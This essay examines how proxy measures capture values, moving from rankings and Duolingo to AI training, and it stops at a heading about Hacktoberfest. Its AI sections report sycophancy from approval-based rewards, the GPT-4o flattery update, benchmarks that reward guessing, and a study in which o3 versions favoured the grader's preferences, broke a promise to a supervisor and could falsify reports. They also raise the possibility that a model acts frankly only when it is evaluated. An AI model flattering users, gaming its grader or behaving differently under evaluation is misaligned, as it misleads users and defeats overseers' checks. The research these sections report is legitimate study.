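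Nguyen's argument that capture is harmful starts from how people arrive at good values. Drawing on the philosopher Elijah Millgram, he says people try out a goal, notice whether living by it leaves them absorbed or miserable, and adjust it. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he at first tried to advance up the standard difficulty scale, which filled his climbing days with dread. Prospect's *C Thi Nguyen*, a review of his book *The Score* (2026), quotes him on this period: "the more desperately I wanted it, the grosser my climbing got". He then began looking for elegant climbs that he could do with control, and came home happy and rested.

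Institutions cannot let people adjust a measure in this way. Medieval England measured land in hides. A hide was enough land to support a family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor soil, and only local people could say how big it should be. An acre is the same everywhere, so a distant official can add acres up, but he can no longer tell from the total how many families the land will feed. Grades, citation counts and rankings resemble acres. They are useful to a large organization because they leave out circumstances, and even a well-intentioned organization can want them.

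Someone who adopts such a measure as her own value therefore stops adjusting it to her life, which Nguyen calls buying values "off the rack".

People do this willingly because clear values are pleasant. In a game, everyone knows what counts as success and how close they are to it, which is a relief from ordinary life. Numbers are also familiar, and people tend to trust what they find easy to take in. A shared number also makes it easier to justify a choice to others, since anyone can understand that a college ranked ninth, while it is hard to explain why it felt right.

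### Evidence that capture happens

Nguyen's main evidence comes from Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder's research on the law school rankings published by *US News & World Report*. American law schools used to pursue different missions, such as serving a poor local community. Once the rankings appeared, a school that spent money on something the rankings did not count would fall in them and then lose applicants and donations. Nguyen accepts that this might be an ordinary case of bad incentives, since administrators could have chased the ranking while privately despising it.

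He thinks the students were different. Espeland and Sauder studied students' online discussions, and most of the students seemed to care about the ranking itself and assumed the goal was to get into the "best" school on the list. But employers care about the rankings too, so a student who talked only about rank might have been thinking about jobs. We can't test this, because we would have to make employers stop caring about rank and see whether students still did.

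The United Nations' Human Development Index comes closer to passing such a test. According to the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, whom Nguyen cites, its creators published it with a long warning that a single ranking grossly oversimplified the quality of life. Governments largely ignored the warning and worked hard to climb the ranking. No money or other concrete reward depended on it, though prestige may have been a reward.

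### A freely chosen step count

A runner might buy a step counter because she knows it will get her out of the house. If she understands how it works, nobody pressures her, and she does run more, it seems presumptuous to tell her that something has gone wrong.

On Nguyen's account, she is using the count as a tool if she asks herself after a few months whether she feels better, and would change the goal if she didn't. If she keeps going when her knees hurt and the running bores her, the count has captured her. Her original consent makes no difference, because the harm comes from having a goal that does not fit her. He compares such consent to agreeing to a phone's licence terms, which a person can accept or reject only as a whole.

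This seems right about the runner with bad knees, but the argument depends on her developing better values without the counter. Nguyen's own history casts some doubt on that. He writes that for his first two decades he thought of exercise as burning calories on a treadmill, and avoided it. His values were poor even though nobody had captured them. A crude goal that gets someone in that position running might lead them to discover what they enjoy about it.

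In *The Value of Value Capture*, a response to an earlier book by Nguyen, Ridge (2021) makes the stronger objection that a captured value can be good for people *because* it is too simple. He imagines a woman who enjoys wine but is at high risk of alcoholism. On any given evening, one glass seems worth the tiny risk, but if she reasons this way every evening, she may ruin her life.

For example, suppose a drink gives her 3 units of pleasure on the evening she has it and makes each of the other 29 evenings that month worse by 0.2. If she thinks only about tonight, drinking is always the better choice. But if she drinks on all 30 evenings, each one gains 3 units and loses 5.8, so every evening is worse than if she had never drunk. Believing that a drink is *never* worth it would protect her, even if the belief is false.

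Ridge points to Nomo, an app that counts a user's time sober to the minute and awards chips for milestones. An app like this may help people hold on to the useful belief. He adds that the details matter, because some evidence suggests that people who believe one drink means disaster are more likely to binge after a lapse.

The woman in the example goes wrong because she doesn't count the other evenings. If she could reliably count them, she would refuse the drink without believing anything false. Ridge's case is therefore strongest for addiction and similar temptations, where people often can't do this in the moment. Nguyen can accept Ridge's case, since he says in his 2024 paper that value capture is a trade-off and not always wrong. But the case doesn't support a department that judges philosophers by their citations, because thinking about whether a paper is good isn't a temptation people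 need protection from.

### A field that needs a shared measure

An individual can put away her step counter, but a large group often cannot act without a number. Nguyen describes, in slightly fictionalized form, how humanities staff at his university united against budget cuts and agreed to ask for 5% more posts and, in the longer term, a 20% increase in the representation of people of colour. He would also have liked to ask for creative work and a variety of intellectual interests, but nobody could think of a way to track those over the years as representatives changed.

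Nguyen calls this *value swamping*, in which people help set a large group's target and the target then crowds out their other values. It is not quite value capture, because no outside body imposed these targets. Better intentions or fuller participation would not prevent value swamping, because people in different circumstances can only agree on what they can all understand.

He therefore supports keeping some shared measures. Vaccination rates and carbon emissions are worth measuring in the same way everywhere because the benefits of coordination are large. People would gain much less from all having the same idea of fitness or good music. He proposes "value federalism", in which people pursue some values on a large scale and keep others for a community or themselves, as countries do when they make some laws nationally and others locally.

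Letting the people affected design the measure may not avoid the problem. Many philosophers now think that a measure can be both accurate and legitimate if its value-laden choices match stakeholders' values, but *We Should not Align Quantitative Measures with Stakeholder Values* (Ohnesorge, 2025) argues against this growing consensus. Nguyen's account of swamping gives a separate reason for doubt, since the staff in his example designed their own targets and still lost much of what they cared about.

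Value federalism can be hard to practise. A lecturer may decide to use her citation count only for funding applications, but she will see it every time she applies for money or promotion. Nguyen told the writer Yascha Mounk that he used to dream of a world without metrics, but now thinks their power and their drawbacks are "inextricably connected". Martin (2026), in *Book Review*, notes that Nguyen writes in *The Score* that he has no "great answer" for how to stop playing somebody else's game.

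### Duolingo

Nguyen's 2020 book, in a passage that Ridge quotes, named the language-learning app Duolingo as a particularly good use of game-like rewards. He reasoned that learning a language is a clear goal, which designers can translate into points "with little loss of content". Some Duolingo users' experience suggests that this was too optimistic.

Duolingo awards experience points (XP) for lessons and other exercises, and counts the consecutive days a person has used the app as a "streak". Users also compete in leagues, which Deconstructor of Fun's *Leagues* describes as weekly leaderboards of 30 people ranked by XP, with ten tiers to climb. The company's aim appears sincere. In Apple's App Store, Duolingo promises lasting knowledge and presents the leaderboards as a way to stay motivated.

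*When Gamification Spoils Your Learning* (Hadi Mogavi, Haq and colleagues, 2022) draws on 357 posts and more than 30,000 comments from nine years of Duolingo's forums, and on interviews with 15 users who said they had misused the rewards. Some users repeated easy exercises for points, and others cheated. One practised until three in the morning and strained a wrist and shoulder. An interviewee who had spent many nights collecting XP recalled "literally seeing real learning as an obstacle to my success".

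Part of the trouble was how many points users needed to keep up in their leagues. One user complained of dropping out of the top league after earning 800 XP in a week, although the app described a goal of 50 XP a day, or 350 XP a week, as "extreme". Another user, in a league where everyone else had ten times as many points, assumed that the others were all cheating and decided to cheat as well.

Some users' reports resemble the results of a removal test. One user's brother lost a 110-day streak and abandoned his account. If he had mainly wanted to learn the language, losing the streak would not have taken away anything he needed. But the streak may have kept him practising for 110 days when he would otherwise have stopped after ten, and we cannot tell from the study whether it did.

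The study can't show how common this is, because Hadi Mogavi and colleagues searched the forums for words such as "cheat" and "harmful" and recruited interviewees who had already had the problem. Even with those search terms, complaints about misuse made up only about 21% of what they found. *The Gamification of Games and Inhibited Play* (Egerton, 2025) quotes Nguyen's distinction between designing an activity to be like a game and a user actually adopting the points as a main motive. Everyone in a league is shown the same leaderboard, but many may hardly look at it.

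The company has better figures, but they only measure how much people use the app. Jorge Mazal, its former chief product officer, wrote in 2023 that introducing leagues had raised the time people spent learning by 17% and tripled the number who used the app for at least an hour a day, five days a week. This is impressive if people spent the extra hours on lessons, but by these measures the person practising until three in the morning would also be a success.

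In a study published in 2021, Xiangying Jiang and colleagues at Duolingo tested the reading and listening of 225 people who had finished the beginners' course in Spanish or French and had used no other course or program. They did about as well as American university students after four semesters, which is good evidence that the lessons can work. But people who finish a long course are unusually persistent, and those who spent their evenings collecting easy points may never have finished it. The study also did not compare users who had leagues with users who did not.

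Duolingo has since changed several features that people complained about. The independent newsletter duoplanet reported that an ordinary lesson now earns 25 XP, or up to 90 with bonuses, so its writer was rising through the leagues without changing study habits. This correction is sensible because it brings the reward closer to the activity the company wants. The newsletter also reported that the company had begun grouping people in leagues by the language they were learning and where they lived. Hadi Mogavi's interviewees had found it unfair to compete with strangers who were studying something quite different.

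In 2025 Duolingo also strengthened the game by letting users compete with their friends on the leaderboards and increasing the rewards for completing all three of a day's "quests". It replaced "hearts", which users lost when they made mistakes, with "energy". According to Peters, in *Duolingo is replacing hearts with energy*, the company wanted a system that felt more motivating and did not punish errors.

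The fastest way to earn points is still not the best way to learn. In Match Madness, users pair words in two languages against the clock, and duoplanet found that its later levels, with a triple bonus, still earned far more than lessons did. A columnist for Android Authority can beat the top levels while thinking about something else and "barely learning anything", but still turns to the game on a Sunday evening when 500 more points would win the league.

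## AI models trained on approval and scored on right answers

Duolingo users can ignore the leaderboard, but training adjusts an AI model until it earns more reward. If the reward favours the wrong behaviour, the model will tend to learn it. This has happened when developers rewarded models for pleasing users, and it may also happen when they judge models by tests on which a guess scores better than "I don't know".

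### From ratings to rewards

A chatbot starts out as a program that predicts the next word in a huge collection of text. Developers then train it further to give good answers. They have no formula for a good answer, so they rely on people's judgements, typically in three steps:

1. The model writes two answers to the same question, and a person picks the better one. Developers collect many such comparisons.
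2. They train a second program, the *reward model*, to predict people's choices. It gives each answer a score, and training adjusts it until the preferred answers tend to score higher.
3. The chatbot writes new answers and the reward model scores them. Training then makes the kinds of answer that score well more likely.

Developers need the reward model because the last step uses far more answers than people could read. In the usual version, if two answers score *r*₁ and *r*₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 1/(1 + *e*^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)). Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of 0.2 means about 55%.

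The score is a proxy for quality, so Goodhart's law applies. People like accurate answers, but many also like hearing that they are right. Suppose the score equals quality plus *b* times flattery, and a user asks what the model thinks of her business plan. A frank answer that points out a flaw has quality 2 and flattery 0, while an answer that praises the plan has quality 1 and flattery 2.

| *b* | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
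|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 2.2 |

When *b* is 0.6, the flattering answer leads by 0.2, so only about 55% of people prefer it. But training favours whichever answer scores higher, so a model trained hard enough would flatter nearly everyone, including the 45% who prefer frankness. Developers usually limit how far training can move a model from its starting point, which makes the shift less extreme but doesn't reverse it.

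*Sycophancy* is the tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Real ratings seem to encourage it. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found in a 2024 paper that sycophancy was common among AI assistants and that people's preference for sycophantic answers was probably part of the cause.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

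On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the company had decided that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

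OpenAI soon published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, in which it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In a longer one on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it explained that it trains models on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The update had added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It had also changed how the model used newer data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

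The business-plan example shows how a minor signal could do this. Suppose *b* is 0.4 in the main signal and 1 in the thumbs signal, since people may enjoy praise more when the plan is their own. The frank answer scores 2 on both signals, while the flattering answer scores 1.8 on the main signal and 3 on the thumbs signal. The flattering answer scores 1.92 overall and loses if the thumbs signal makes up a tenth of the total, but it scores 2.04 and wins if the thumbs signal makes up a fifth. OpenAI did not give the real weights in either account, so the example shows only that a small addition can be enough to change which answer wins.

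Before the release, OpenAI had run its standard sets of test questions, which gave generally good results, and an A/B test, in which a small number of users got the new version and seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no test required for release measured it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' impressions and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

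The A/B test was unlikely to expose the problem. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and how much people used the model, so it would favour flattery for much the same reason the new reward signal did. The expert testers' impressions didn't depend on whether users were pleased, and OpenAI later said those impressions had been a sign of something important.

OpenAI's sincerity is easier to establish here than Facebook's was in 2018. Its Model Spec, a published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. The company also withdrew the update within days, though public complaints gave it a commercial reason to do so. The evidence about what caused the sycophancy is weaker. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report training the same update without the thumbs signal, which would have shown how much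 that signal contributed.

OpenAI promised to let problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process and let some users volunteer to try models early. The company said it had not fully recognized how many people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Sycophancy is more serious when somebody asks whether to leave her husband than when she shares a poem, where empty praise does little harm.

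### What flattering answers do to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of personal advice in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first gave three sets of prompts to 11 models, including GPT-4o and models from Anthropic, Google and Meta, and measured how often the answers endorsed what the user had done or was considering.

| Prompts | Answers endorsing the user's action |
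|---|---|
| 3,027 requests for advice | 48 points above the human rate of 39% |
| 2,000 online posts whose authors other users had judged to be in the wrong | 51% |
| 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature | 47% |

The study's best-known result is that AI models endorse users' actions 49% more often than people do. The 49 appears to be the average of 48, 51 and 47, which would make it a difference in percentage points. A percentage increase is undefined for the online posts, where the human endorsement rate was zero because the researchers had selected posts that the community condemned.

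The rates also exclude answers that took no clear side. For the statements about harmful acts, a typical model took a side in only 1,432 of its 6,560 answers. If it endorsed the statement in 47% of those, it explicitly did so in about a tenth of all its answers. That is much less alarming than 47%, but still a lot for statements about lying and forgery.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being in a dispute in which the consensus of an online community was that they were in the wrong. They then read an answer that either took their side or agreed with the community. In the third, participants spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not. The table compares people who got sycophantic answers with those who did not.

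| Experiment | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, answer credited to a person or to AI | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, live chat | +25% | −10% |

The live chat is closest to how people use chatbots, and its effects were the smallest. Some participants may have been in the right, in which case their reluctance to apologize was reasonable. The imagined disputes avoid this problem, but people had less at stake in them. All three experiments compared flattery with frank advice rather than with no advice, so some of the difference may come from frank advice making people more willing to apologize. The experiments also measured what people intended to do, not whether they later apologized.

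These results didn't change significantly when the answer sounded warm rather than neutral, or when participants thought a person had written it. A company therefore probably couldn't solve the problem by making its chatbot sound more like a machine or reminding users that it is one.

Participants also rated the sycophantic answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, reported that the sycophantic answers were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or that person's point of view. Users may not notice this omission, so they have little reason to rate the answer lower. Social media companies can sometimes correct for impulsive clicks by asking people what they want, but asking would not help here because people also say they prefer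 the flattering answer.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy, though some have evidently tried, as OpenAI did after April 2025. GPT-4o and the study's other models are old by late 2026 standards, so these percentages don't measure how today's assistants behave.

### Tests that reward guessing

Approval can also encourage false confidence. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that people who rate answers often prefer confident answers to ones that admit doubt. *Benchmarks*, the standard sets of questions that developers use to compare models, add to this pressure. Most give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know".

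*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this scoring helps to explain why models keep stating plausible falsehoods, known as hallucinations. If a model has a probability *p* of being right about somebody's birthday, its expected score is *p* for answering and 0 for admitting that it doesn't know. Guessing therefore has a higher expected score whenever *p* is above zero, even if the model is picking one of 365 days at random.

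Now suppose a wrong answer costs *c* points. The expected score for answering becomes:

*p* − (1 − *p*)·*c*

Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a level of confidence *t* and setting the penalty at *t*/(1 − *t*). Answering then beats "I don't know" only if:

*p* > (1 − *p*)·*t*/(1 − *t*)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *t* gives *p* − *p*·*t* > *t* − *p*·*t*, which simplifies to *p* > *t*. The model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds the chosen level. A level of 50% requires a penalty of 1 point, 75% requires 3 points, and 90% requires 9. (The paper gives 2 points for 75%, which doesn't match its own formula.)

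The right level depends on what the answer is for. Someone trying to remember an actor's name may welcome a guess that is probably wrong, but a nurse checking a dose would not. Kalai and colleagues therefore want each test to state its level in the instructions, so that a model can answer more cautiously when errors would do more harm.

OpenAI's blog post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives results for two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

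| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| No answer | 1% | 52% |

The older o4-mini scores slightly better on the usual measure, the share of right answers, although it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers as the newer model. The newer model gives 2 fewer right answers per hundred questions but 49 fewer wrong ones, so it would rank higher if more than 2/49 of a point (about 0.04) were deducted for each wrong answer. With a penalty of a full point, both models would score below zero, which is lower than a program that always replied "I don't know".

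Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth gave partial credit, but possibly less than it gave to a passable answer containing falsehoods. They argue that adding a few special tests for hallucination will not help much while the main tests still reward guessing.

The false statements originate in the first stage of training, not in the scoring, because some facts follow no pattern that a model could learn. Kalai and colleagues show that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has completed only this stage should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to admit when it doesn't know, but they think the tests discourage developers from doing this. Their proof concerns the best strategy on a test, and doesn't show how much benchmarks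 influence the way companies train their models. The two OpenAI models differ in too many other ways to settle that question.

Even so, OpenAI's figures suggest that developers have some freedom to limit guessing. Of every 76 questions that o4-mini failed to answer correctly, it guessed wrongly on 75. The newer model guessed wrongly on 26 of every 78, or a third. OpenAI built it while most benchmarks still rewarded guessing, so the scoring doesn't make frequent guessing inevitable.

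A low guessing rate does not necessarily mean few errors, because the rate covers only the questions a model fails to answer correctly. A model that knows 90% of the answers and guesses on half of the rest is wrong 5% of the time. One that knows 40% and guesses on 11% of the rest is wrong 6.6% of the time.

### Whether these models abandoned a value

Van de Poel argues that AI systems, unlike dikes and bread knives, can lose a value by adapting to what happens around them. Adapting can help a system keep serving its designers' aim in unexpected conditions, but it can also lead the system to stop serving that aim, even in normal use. Van de Poel says that such a system has "disembodied" the value.

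A hypothetical tutoring program adjusts its hints to each class. Its designers want pupils to learn, and at first the hints help them do so. The program also tracks which hints keep pupils working, and pupils are less likely to quit when a hint gives away most of the answer. Over a few months the program shifts towards such hints and stops helping pupils learn, though nobody has changed its design.

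GPT-4o fits this description only in part. OpenAI made the April update by training a new version with a new mixture of rewards and releasing it in place of the old one. The model did not gradually change itself while people used it. The new version looks more like van de Poel's badly designed pacemaker, which fails to serve a value its makers intended. The memory feature is closer to the description, since it lets a model's answers to a user change over time. OpenAI said that memory had worsened sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

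The answer changes if the system includes OpenAI and its users as well as the model. Users press the thumbs-up button, the company turns their ratings into rewards, and the next version gives them more of what they approved of. That larger system did adapt to its surroundings and temporarily lost some of its honesty. Van de Poel applies his account to whole sociotechnical systems, so he could accept this description.

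Guessing is harder to describe as a lost value. Kalai and colleagues reproduce a chart showing that GPT-4's confidence in its answers to multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, the training stage that uses rewards, and matched it less closely afterwards. The earlier match was a by-product of learning to predict text, and nobody had designed the model for it. Under van de Poel's conditions, honesty about uncertainty was therefore never an embodied value, so the model could not disembody it. It is simpler to say that the scoring was wrong from the start, as it was in the school that gave a point for every book.

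Developers can fix an error in the reward by correcting the scoring rule. But a system that keeps adapting after release can drift from its purpose again, so its developers would also have to keep checking it or restrict how it can change.

### Models that learn what the grader rewards

A correct reward may still teach a model the wrong lesson. If a grader always rewards honest answers, a model could learn to be honest, or it could learn to do whatever the grader rewards. Models that learned either lesson would behave the same way until the grader made a mistake or was absent.

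In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call the second tendency *reward-seeking*. They looked for it in four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a training run that was meant to improve its abilities and included no safety training. In one example, a user asked a late version for an odd number, but a stray block of text revealed that a grader was rewarding even ones, and the model gave an even number.

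Examples like this are only suggestive, because the researchers picked out striking ones. They also could not rely on telling a model what its grader preferred and observing its response, because the model might treat the information as false or detect the test. Instead, they trained copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewarded one style of computer code and users who preferred another. For a second copy, the preferences were reversed. If each copy then tended to write in the style its documents attributed to the grader, the model was favoring the grader's preference over the users'.

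The documents had to cover both the grader and the users, because a model that had learned only about the grader's taste might assume that users shared it and adopt the style to please them. The researchers also ran the comparison with OpenAI's leadership in place of the users, and with an invented European law that they expected to have little effect.

On average across 14 coding tests, versions from later in training sided with the grader more strongly, while their choices between the other parties changed much less. The shift toward the grader was clear on two of the study's four main tests and mixed on the other two.

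In a further experiment on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it needed that tool to complete its task. Some copies had learned from the documents that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and others had learned the reverse. The table shows how often they broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
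|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's 87% rate of breaking the promise was close to its rate before it had seen any of the documents. It largely stopped when it learned from documents that the grader rewarded honesty, even though the same documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, gave a similar pattern.

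Højmark and colleagues changed what the model had learned about its reward, and the late version's honesty changed with it. This resembles the removal test for a child who reads to win prizes.

OpenAI could respond to GPT-4o's flattery by correcting its rewards and testing for sycophancy before each release. Højmark and colleagues' result suggests that these fixes might not work on a reward-seeking model. Such a model might pass the test by being frank whenever it seemed to be under evaluation, and training against flattery might teach it only where graders penalize flattery. They did not test sycophancy, so this is only a possibility.

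The researchers checked their method on models when they already knew whom each had been trained to please. It mostly identified the right party, but on three of the four tests it wrongly suggested that a model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. It also gave the expected result for a model that another group, Redwood Research, had trained to cheat on coding tasks. Training that model to cheat raised its average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points.

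The main finding comes from a single training run and mostly short coding tasks. The versions of o3 had not received the safety training that might have reduced the effect, and training on invented documents may have changed them in ways the researchers did not intend.

Newer models show related signs. Højmark and colleagues cite a report on Claude Opus 4.8 in which Anthropic found internal signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. A model can be aware of a grader without trying to please it, but with Claude Fable 5, Anthropic also found that counteracting the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and reduced the reward it earned in training.

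## How to specify and check what a system rewards

The school in the opening example could have found the fault in its reading programme with simple division. Philosophers, game designers and engineers have developed methods for catching such faults early, in which designers state the value they want to serve and then work out what the system must do to serve it. These methods give less guidance on rewards, so designers also need to check what people can earn and how.

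### From a value to a requirement

In a 2013 chapter, van de Poel proposed that engineers build a *value hierarchy*. Delft Design for Values (2018) explains that they do this by translating values into norms, and norms into design requirements. Van de Poel's example is housing for hens, such as battery cages. If the value is animal welfare, one norm might be that hens need room to move, and a matching requirement might be a minimum floor area per bird, which an inspector can measure.

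*Chapter 20 Translating Values into Design Requirements* (2023), a summary of the chapter, names two relations between the levels of the hierarchy. Designers *specify* each idea by making it more concrete at the level below, and they pursue each item *for the sake of* the one above it. The floor area is there for the sake of room to move, which is there for the sake of welfare.

Before specifying a value, designers have to decide what it means. Van de Poel calls this *conceptualization* in slides hosted by KNVI, a Dutch association of information professionals. A philosopher can do much of it without specialist knowledge, but specifying how much space hens need, for example, requires someone who knows hens.

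In the reading programme, the value was love of reading, the norm might have been that pupils should read often, and the requirement was a point for each finished book. The point exists for the sake of reading often. But van de Poel also wants the norms to be sufficient for the value, and it is useful to check in the same way whether the requirement is sufficient for the norm. Designers can ask whether somebody could meet the requirement without following the norm. A pupil could do so by finishing six thin books in the time he used to spend on one novel.

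### Discovery, translation and verification

The method used to design RAPUNSEL, the programming game whose scoring rewarded shared code, became the basis of the Values at Play research project. The method has three activities, which designers repeat throughout a project.

*Discovery* produces a list of the relevant values. Flanagan and colleagues suggest looking in four places: the project's own definition, the detailed design choices, the designers' commitments, and the users' commitments. RAPUNSEL's definition included gender equity, and cooperation emerged as a value when the team designed the rewards. The team learned most about users' values from prototypes, and notes that what people say in focus groups does not always match what they do in tests.

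*Translation* turns the values into features. When two values conflict, designers first look for a feature that serves both, which Flanagan and colleagues call "dissolving" the conflict. A school that wants to celebrate reading without embarrassing slow readers could replace the wall chart of names with a single total for the class. If no such feature exists, the designers have to compromise or decide which value matters more.

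*Verification* checks whether the features serve the values, through prototypes, interviews and other tests. It also checks that a new feature has not undone an earlier decision. For example, reporting reading as a class total might spare slow readers from embarrassment, but adding a prize for the week's best reader could expose them to it again.

Verification can't wait until the end, because designers can drift from their aim gradually as they work. This happened to the students who set out to make a game about racial tension and ended up with a "rumble game". The course that Belman and colleagues describe therefore has classmates review each other's unfinished games. Reviewers ask whether it is clear which values the game is about, and whether players interpret it differently from what its designers expected. When one student tried a game on three players, only one understood it as intended.

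Both questions concern what a game conveys, but players could understand that a game is about racial tension and still discover that fighting is the way to win. Another group working on the same subject changed what counted as winning. Players could achieve friendly relations between black and white characters, but the game continued because other characters could still behave badly and spoil those relations. A reviewer could catch more problems of this kind by also asking how players can win most quickly.

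### Value-based engineering

In 2016 the IEEE, a professional association of engineers, began developing a standard process for handling ethical concerns during design, later published as IEEE 7000. *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2020) describes the approach behind it. Sarah Spiekermann wrote the standard's early drafts, so the paper is by one of its main supporters.

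The approach is for companies that follow fixed procedures and need to know who should do what. It has 14 requirements and 20 recommendations but no set list of values, because each company must work out which values matter for its own product. Staff describe the planned system and its surroundings, then consult the people it will affect, including those who will never use it. They use ethical theories to identify the values at stake, then turn those values into technical requirements.

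Spiekermann and Winkler tried this with a start-up that offered medical consultations by video. Its doctors would make a first diagnosis, write prescriptions and sick notes, and refer patients to specialists whom other doctors rated highly. The list of 20 stakeholders included students who might want a sick note on the day of an exam, and young doctors who lacked the reputation to get a good rating. Easier sick notes reward people for claiming to be ill, and a rating from colleagues is a proxy for skill that may favour doctors who are just well known.

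The approach also makes a company answerable for its partners. The start-up planned to store health records with an outside cloud service. If hackers broke into that service, patients would stop trusting the start-up, however secure its own computers were. Spiekermann and Winkler recommend choosing partners who will let the company inspect their systems. They concede that this is hard with standard commercial services, where customers have little say in how the service is run.

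### A full check on a homework forum

A hypothetical online forum shows how to add a check of the rewards. Secondary-school pupils post maths problems there, and their classmates answer. The company that runs the forum says it wants pupils to help one another understand maths.

The company first decides to count the forum as working if a pupil who asked for help can solve a similar problem alone a week later. It writes this down before collecting any data, so that nobody can later pick whichever measure looks best.

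Next, it lists what earns a reward. An answer earns 2 points, plus 10 more if the pupil who asked accepts it. Points determine a pupil's place on a leaderboard, and the forum shows answers from high scorers first, so visibility is a reward too.

Then staff look for the easiest way to earn points. They try several ways of answering, time each one and estimate how often pupils would accept the answer.

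| Way of answering | Minutes | Chance of acceptance | Expected points | Points per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining the method | 10 | 80% | 10 | 1 |
| Giving only the final answer | 2 | 50% | 7 | 3.5 |
| Pasting in a chatbot's explanation | 1 | 80% | 10 | 10 |

A bare answer is rewarded three and a half times as much as an explanation, which is the kind of fault the company was looking for. The chatbot case is harder to judge, because its explanation may be excellent and the pupil who asked may learn from it, but no classmate has really helped her. Whether this is a failure depends on whether the company cares more about pupils understanding maths or about pupils helping one another. The company did not separate these aims when it stated the value, so it now has to choose between them or find a way to serve both.

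The table shows only what pupils could do, so the company also runs a trial to see what they will do. It randomly picks 20 of 40 similar classes to have points and a leaderboard. The other 20 use the same forum without them. The company assigns whole classes because pupils answer their classmates. If only half of a class could earn points, the other half would still read answers written for points.

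A week after a pupil asks a question, the forum gives them a similar problem to solve alone, and nobody earns anything for this. The table gives invented results for one term, in which each group asks 4,000 questions.

| | With points | Without points |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 3,600 | 2,400 |
| Solved the later problem after getting an answer | 45% | 65% |
| Solved it after getting no answer | 25% | 25% |
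| Solved it, all pupils who asked | 43% | 49% |

The points raise the number of answers by half, a great success by that measure, but they harm results on the later problem. The last row gives the fairest comparison because it includes pupils who got no answer. Without points, classmates may have answered only the easier questions, which would make their answers look better than they were.

The results do not show that abolishing the points would be enough, since 40% of questions went unanswered without them. If the company could get 90% of questions answered while keeping the 65% success rate, about 61% of pupils would solve the later problem. It might try a rota, or give points only for questions that have waited a day. It would then have to look for the easiest way to earn those points too.

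The company could also remove the points in the following term to see whether they had crowded out pupils' own wish to help.

### Three responses to a gap

In his paper on embedding values in AI systems, van de Poel writes that designers can respond to a gap between a system's intended and realized values by changing how people use the system, changing its design, or revising the intended values. The right choice depends largely on whether the gap appears when people use the system as its designers intended.

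Suppose pupils on the forum learn well except in a few classes where teachers, against the company's instructions, count points towards grades. The company can persuade those teachers to stop without changing the software. If pupils everywhere follow the instructions and still post answers without explanations, changing how people use the forum will not be enough, and the company has to change how it awards points.

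The third response is to add a value to the design aims when a system causes a harm that nobody anticipated. The forum might teach maths well but let everyone see who asks the most questions, so that classmates tease those students. If the company had considered only learning and helpfulness, it would have to add privacy to its aims and redesign the forum to protect it. Van de Poel gives the example of an AI system that unexpectedly discriminates, which may lead its designers to add fairness to the values they design for.

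Companies have reason to prefer the first response because it is usually cheap and blames users. One safeguard is to check how much the system rewards the unwanted behaviour. After a notice asks pupils to write fuller answers, a bare answer still earns three and a half times as many points per minute as a fuller one, so the notice will mostly influence pupils who did not care about points anyway.

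### Hacktoberfest's T-shirts

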